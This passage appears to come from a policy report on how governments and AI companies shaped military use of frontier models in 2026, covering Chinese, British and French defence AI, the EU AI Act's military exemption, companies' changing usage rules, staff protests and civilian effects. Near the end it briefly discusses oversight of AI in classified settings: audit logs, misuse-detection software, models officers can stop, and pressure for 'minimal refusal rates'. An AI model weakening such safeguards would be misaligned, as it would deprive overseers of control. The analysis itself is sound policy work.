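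Beijing has been much less restrictive with models. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee also cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The committee and the developer have reasons to stress the danger, but NIST also called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

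This policy may be changing. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. It could restrict access to future models, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Britain's American suppliers

In Britain, as in the United States, intelligence and targeting were early priorities for AI. The British Army first used AI in the field in 2021, during an exercise in Estonia, to process information about terrain and surroundings. The Ministry of Defence sets its own AI priorities, guided since June 2025 by a Strategic Defence Review. The review's main digital project is a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The government promised more than £1 billion for it.

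The ministry's best-known AI supplier is Palantir, the company behind Maven. The ministry and Palantir signed a £75 million agreement in 2022. In September 2025 they announced a partnership to develop AI for planning and targeting, with work that could be worth up to £750 million over five years. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and to make London its European defence headquarters. In December 2025 the ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition.

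Google won a £400 million contract in September 2025 to provide a secure cloud for the ministry. European companies, including the German firm Helsing, also supply it with military AI, but the two largest of these deals went to American companies.

Britain relies on contracts and location to keep control. Google's service runs in British data centres, cut off from the public internet, and the ministry says it keeps control of its data in Palantir's software. A 2021 law also lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds. The law didn't exist in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories. DeepMind is still based in London, but it now develops Google's frontier models.

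Britain's most unusual asset is the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It later tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which most governments could not use. The institute also works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, so what it learns about cyberattacks or weapons can reach the armed forces.

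This access depends on the companies' goodwill, since no British law requires them to submit a model. Like NIST's testing agreements, it does not give commanders or power companies a model to use. Britain got no exemption from the June 2026 export order, despite the institute's close relationship with Anthropic.

*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of American policy from China's Fudan University, predicts that this kind of dependence will grow and that access to frontier models will depend on a buyer's security record and political relationships as well as its money. Britain would probably do better than most countries under such a system, though it would still need American approval.

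### France's agreement with Mistral

France centralises its military AI work in the ministerial agency for defence AI (AMIAD). The agency supervises all the armed forces ministry's AI projects, according to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans. It also builds and deploys systems itself, which gives it a wider role than the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

In March 2025 the Ministère des Armées announced that AMIAD had signed a first memorandum with Mistral, the leading French developer of language models. It also announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, an elite engineering school, and a programme to develop robots that operate in packs.

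A larger agreement followed on 16 December 2025. It lasts three years and is meant to support data analysis, staff work and faster operational decisions, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Under the agreement, all the armed forces can use Mistral's models and services. So can bodies linked to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

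France chose a national supplier to protect its sovereignty. The models run on France's own infrastructure, so a foreign government could not cut them off by ordering a company to close its service. Mistral's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) describes the goal as "technological independence". France signed the agreement six months before the American export order on Anthropic's models. Mistral and AMIAD are also jointly researching robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data.

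France still depends on American companies. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips and has American investors. The ministry's classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, came from a partnership between France's Orange and America's Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The American government could therefore make the next machine harder to buy, though it could not easily stop France from using Asgard. French domestic intelligence also renewed its contract with Palantir in December 2025, the same month as the Mistral agreement. Officials evidently thought that replacing a working system would be worse than continuing to depend on an American supplier.

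France also accepts weaker models, because Mistral's are less capable than the best American ones. The gap hardly matters for summarising reports or searching archives, but it matters more for finding software flaws, where a small advantage can decide who finds a flaw first.

### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not restrict any of this. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. It also excludes systems outside the EU if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

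The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Suppose a French company sells a system that identifies people in drone video. If only the army uses it, for military purposes, the Act does not apply. If the company also sells it to the police, the police version has to meet the Act's rules, including strict limits on identifying people in public places. The same is true if the army later lends its system to the police, even temporarily. The Act would also cover the gendarmerie, a French force with military status that does ordinary police work, when it investigates a burglary, because the exemption depends on what the system is used for, not on who uses it.

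Despite the exemption, Mistral must still meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models, such as documenting them, because it sells these models to businesses. A version built only for the armed forces would be much easier to exclude from the Act.

The exemption exists mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, whose governments would hardly have accepted common rules on it, and because, according to the Act's preamble, international law is a better framework for the use of force. The second reason is reasonable for weapons, but the laws of war barely cover a military database of a country's own citizens. The Act does not define "national security", which gives governments an incentive to apply the label to border control or the surveillance of protesters. The EU's highest court has held in other cases that invoking national security is not enough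 on its own to escape EU law, so a government that did this could lose in court.

Britain has left the EU, so the Act would not apply there in any case. In France, national law and the ministry's policies set the limits on military AI, much as the Pentagon's directives do in the United States.

### Direction, dependence and a paid alternative

| | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | Party leaders; individual units choose many purchases | Ministry of Defence | Armed forces ministry, through AMIAD |
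| Early uses | Requests for data analysis, surveillance and decision support | Terrain data, intelligence and targeting | Data analysis and staff work |
| Kept under national control | Chip imports; possibly the best future models | Data and classified computing | The models and the machines they run on |
| Main dependence | American-designed chips | American companies | American-designed chips |

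China's government has the most power over its companies, but it seems to use that power less on models than on chips. Commercial laboratories built DeepSeek and Qwen, and the PLA adopted them afterwards. Because the weights are public, no Chinese developer can do what Anthropic did and hold the military to its usage restrictions. The PLA therefore has free models that their suppliers cannot switch off, a protection that Trump's June memorandum tries to secure by contract.

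France has bought much the same protection from Mistral. Britain has better tools than France and learns earlier what new models can do, but it is more exposed to decisions in Washington. It could reduce that risk cheaply by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own machines for routine work. Such a model would not replace one like Mythos 5 in cyber defence, and neither Britain nor France has a domestic equivalent.

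It is impossible to say which approach has produced the strongest military AI. China's public record consists mostly of requests and small contracts, and contains hardly any evidence of performance. France's shows which organisations may use Mistral's models, but there seem to be no published figures on how many people use them or for what. The Pentagon's user counts for GenAI.mil are inflated, but France and China have no equivalent figures.

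## Effects on companies, research and civilian users

The Chinese army can adapt an open-weight model without asking its developer, but the American military mostly needs companies that are willing to sell to it. Between 2018 and 2026, the leading American developers became much more willing to do so. Government demand was one reason, but OpenAI and Google had dropped their main restrictions before the Pentagon began to insist on "any lawful use" terms. The effects on research and civilian users are even harder to measure, because nobody knows when or how the companies would have released the same models without government involvement.

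### How the companies changed their rules

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and Google let its contract expire. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts the contract's value at a few million dollars, so Google gave up little revenue.

Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or other technologies mainly intended to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

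Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it. The company still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or only general-purpose technology.

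Google seems to have applied that distinction a year later. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records reviewed for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. In April Google agreed to supply its general-purpose model, Gemini, for classified work. The distinction keeps Google's engineers from designing weapons, but it limits the military much less, because the military could use Gemini to help choose targets.

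OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) drew attention to the deletion, which OpenAI's list of changes describes only as making the policy clearer. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this. That uncertainty is a good reason to exempt defensive work, but it hardly explains removing the whole ban. OpenAI kept a separate ban on using its models to develop or use weapons.

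That ban still applies to ordinary customers. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, nobody may use its services for weapons, or for national security without its approval. But OpenAI can grant partners exceptions case by case. Its July 2026 principles for such partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They do not rule out targeting or offensive operations.

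The principles may also be looser than OpenAI's February promise that the Pentagon could not use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls that restriction consistent with the principles. Yet the principles do not require a person to approve every action. They seem to permit a weapon that selects its own targets, as long as people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. This standard is close to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

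Anthropic has long made exceptions for governments too. In late 2025, its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed selected agencies to use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design or use weapons, conduct domestic surveillance or carry out malicious cyber operations. ConductAtlas' archived *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) shows that the company kept the power to tailor its rules for government customers.

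Anthropic was less opposed to military drones than its dispute with the Pentagon might suggest. During the dispute, it entered the drone swarm contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Its entry is consistent with its stated objection to fully autonomous weapons if a person directs the swarm, but Anthropic is a poor example of a company that refuses to work on weapons.

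| Company | Earlier limit | What changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed in February 2025 | General promises about law and human rights; "any lawful use" on classified networks |
| OpenAI | No military use | Removed in January 2024 | Approval needed for national security work; some uses ruled out for every partner |
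| Anthropic | No weapons or domestic surveillance | Exceptions for selected agencies | Two limits that the Pentagon rejected; excluded from its supply chain |

The Pentagon's 2026 demands can't easily explain the first two changes, because OpenAI removed its ban two years before Hegseth issued his AI strategy and Google dropped its pledge eleven months before. Both companies probably saw a growing market and expected competitors to enter it. The Pentagon's influence on the contracts that followed is much clearer, because it insisted on the wording and punished the company that refused.

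### What staff protest achieved

The 2018 protest kept Google's pledge in place for almost seven years. It did not stop Maven, which continued with Palantir.

Staff organised again when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In March 2026 more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

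Protesters had some success at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company should not have rushed its Pentagon deal, which looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then negotiated additional wording, seen by Axios, that bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, even with personal data it has bought. Anthropic had objected to this use of purchased data, which American law permits without a warrant.

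This is a real concession on paper, though the wording covers only intentional surveillance. The Intercept (2026) also noted that OpenAI offered outsiders no proof that the contract protected its red lines. Besides pressure from staff, the company faced a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee had resigned, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

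Google staff achieved much less. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not enforce limits on a network it could not see into. Google confirmed the deal the next day.

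Google's terms also appear weaker than OpenAI's. The contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that this wording gives Google no contractual guarantee. According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), Google has no veto over lawful government decisions and apparently must help adjust its safety settings on request. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses could undermine its guarantees too.

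Several people left Google over this work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* lobbying Dean and writing directly to the chief executive before giving up. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June. In October Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, resigned over the company's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Liguori said such work would make it easier to escalate the brutality of war (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

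Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November Google told its British staff it would not enforce this ban against former employees. That makes it easier for outsiders to learn about the company's military work, but the contracts stayed in force. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that Google told the BBC it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

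Employees have lost bargaining power since 2018. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs had weakened them and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. The Pentagon also has more suppliers, so it is less affected when one refuses. Refusing may also do the company more harm, as Anthropic's exclusion showed.

### Evidence that state money steers research

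Economists have measured how government spending changes what companies develop, although not for frontier models. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) covers industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France. Because governments often fund industries that are already growing, the study used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics, to predict how much public money each industry would receive. When government-funded research rose by 10 percent, companies' own research spending rose by about 5 to 6 percent, which means that public money attracted private money instead of replacing it.

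During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities for radar and many other technologies. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares places and fields that received more of this work with those that received less, before and after the war. The places that received more became centres of invention in the same fields, with more high-technology jobs and new firms. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

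The study closest to AI is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman. It examines Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts from police and other security agencies. Some agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a company far more video to train on. Companies with contracts from these agencies later released substantially more commercial software than companies whose contracts came with little data. Both groups had won government contracts, so the difference is probably not only due to better companies winning them.

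Together, these studies make it very plausible that a government can steer a technology for decades. Whether the Pentagon is doing this to frontier models depends on how much it spends and what the companies receive besides money.

### Why the results may not carry over

The Pentagon's direct spending on models is small compared with the developers' other business. Its four 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each over two years, or at most $400 million a year in total. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so even a fully spent contract would be well under 1 percent of either company's annual revenue. eWeek reported that Google's classified deal amended its existing $200 million contract, which is worth less than 0.1 percent of the $240 billion order backlog that Google's cloud business had in April.

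Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Even if they spent only $200 billion, the four contracts would add 0.2 percent. If every government dollar attracted another dollar of private research, a generous assumption, the total would still be only 0.4 percent. The wartime research office had so much influence partly because it was by far the largest funder in many of its fields.

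Beraja and colleagues' finding about data probably doesn't transfer well either. OpenAI does not train its public models on what staff enter into GenAI.mil, and a company could hardly put classified files into a commercial product. The 2025 contracts do promise companies test data and military briefings, from which they could learn what demanding customers need, but that is a much weaker advantage than millions of hours of video.

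Small contracts can still matter if they take up the time of a company's few engineers with security clearances. While those engineers install a model on a Secret network, they are not improving the company's civilian products. Pentagon work may also help a company win larger orders, such as the Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in which Google has a share. Nobody has published figures showing that either effect changed a company's research.

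The historical results probably apply better to drones, where governments are the main buyers. The Pentagon asked Congress to give its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $54.6 billion for 2027, according to The Next Web, over 270 times the ceiling of one contract for AI models. Congress may grant less, but spending on that scale could plausibly draw engineers and private investors into military autonomy for years.

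For frontier models, access rules and contract terms seem to matter more than government spending. The Commerce Department spent almost nothing on its June 2026 order, yet the order cut off every customer, American and foreign, from two of the world's best models. The exclusion of Anthropic threatened its sales to any company that also worked for the Pentagon. "Any lawful use" terms have shaped the contracts of Anthropic's main competitors, even though the Pentagon is a minor customer for all of them.

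### Published safety research

Moving tests into classified settings clearly helps with some dangers, because officials who know how foreign hackers or weapons designers work can ask a model questions that an academic could not. Government testers can also publish useful results, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done with its reports on the Mythos models.

Other researchers cannot check a secret test or build on it. If the NSA's director decides that a model falls below the classified threshold, a university team cannot find out whether the test missed something. The team may not be free to run its own test either, because OpenAI's usage policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Together, the government's secrecy and the company's rule leave fewer people able to examine a model independently.

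Classified use also hides failures from developers, who are best placed to fix them. Companies find many problems by watching how customers use their models, but they can do little of this on networks cut off from their own. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have a limited view of sensitive work, and suggests audit logs and software that detects misuse. It has also offered to help official overseers, whose small teams cannot review fast AI systems by hand. Such tools could help, provided overseers get access to the logs and report faults to the developer.

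Government demand might also improve research on reliability and control. An army has good reason to want a model that behaves predictably and that officers can stop, and Trump's June memorandum requires both. Civilian products would benefit from the same methods. But the Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates" partly conflicts with this aim, since a refusal can be a safeguard. There is no public example yet of an important safety method that exists because a national security agency asked for it.

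Nobody seems to have counted the safety papers that companies withheld because of government work, or the researchers who changed subject. The resignations, including that of Turner, a safety researcher at Google, are better documented, but a handful of departures is weak evidence about a whole field. A useful study would compare how much each company published on cyber and weapons risks before and after it took on classified work, though the results would be hard to interpret because companies also keep findings secret from competitors.

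### What civilian users gained and lost

Civilians have benefited when defenders used early access to repair common software. The thousands of flaws found through Project Glasswing are the best evidence, although Anthropic itself chose to restrict access. AI companies' relationships with governments have also given some public bodies access to models. In July 2026 OpenAI announced cyber defence partnerships with eight countries, including Japan, Germany and Poland, and with EU institutions. It was also giving selected American and allied partners in public health and biodefence wider access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind. These announcements describe who may use the models but do not report any results.

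The burden fell on people outside these groups. Most users had to wait for GPT-5.6 after the government asked OpenAI to limit its release. When Claude Fable 5 returned, its stricter filter made it slightly worse for programmers who had no part in the dispute over it. Nobody seems to have measured how much work was lost or how many attacks the restrictions prevented.

The June order offers a rare chance to measure the effect of suddenly losing access to a model, because it removed Anthropic's two newest models without warning and left its competitors' models running. Researchers could compare companies that relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that used another developer's model. Changes in how quickly the two groups shipped software or patched flaws would give a fair estimate of the effect. The estimate would be only a rough guide to longer outages, since this one lasted less than three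 weeks and began only three days after the models' release.

### How customers plan for losing a model

In 2026, companies had to plan for a sudden export order or the government's exclusion of a model's developer, as well as the usual risks that a supplier might fail or raise its prices. The exclusion of Claude's developer left contractors unsure where they could still use the model. Trump's June memorandum tries to protect agencies from their suppliers, but civilian customers have no comparable protection from government decisions like these.

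There is little evidence that customers have changed their plans. Law firms have told clients to find out where their software uses a particular model, but law firms have an interest in warning clients, so these warnings are weak evidence of what the clients did. One customer sued over the loss of Fable 5. There seems to be no good survey of how many companies now keep a substitute ready.

The two cases suggest that a sensible plan would include a tested fallback model. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout the June order, so a customer that had tested its product on Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening with some loss of quality. That precaution is easy to take, but it would not help a defence contractor told to stop using all of Anthropic's products. That contractor would need a model from a second developer, or an open-weight model on its own machines.

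Switching to another developer's model takes time because instructions written for one model often work less well on another, and the customer has to test the results again. Most businesses would need far less than the seven months or so that the Pentagon took to replace Claude, because they have no classified systems. A hospital or bank with its own approval rules might still need weeks, which is longer than Fable 5 was offline.

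Keeping a second model also costs money, and a small firm may reasonably decide to accept the risk. For a hospital that uses a model to schedule operations, a simpler fallback may be making sure staff can still schedule them by hand.
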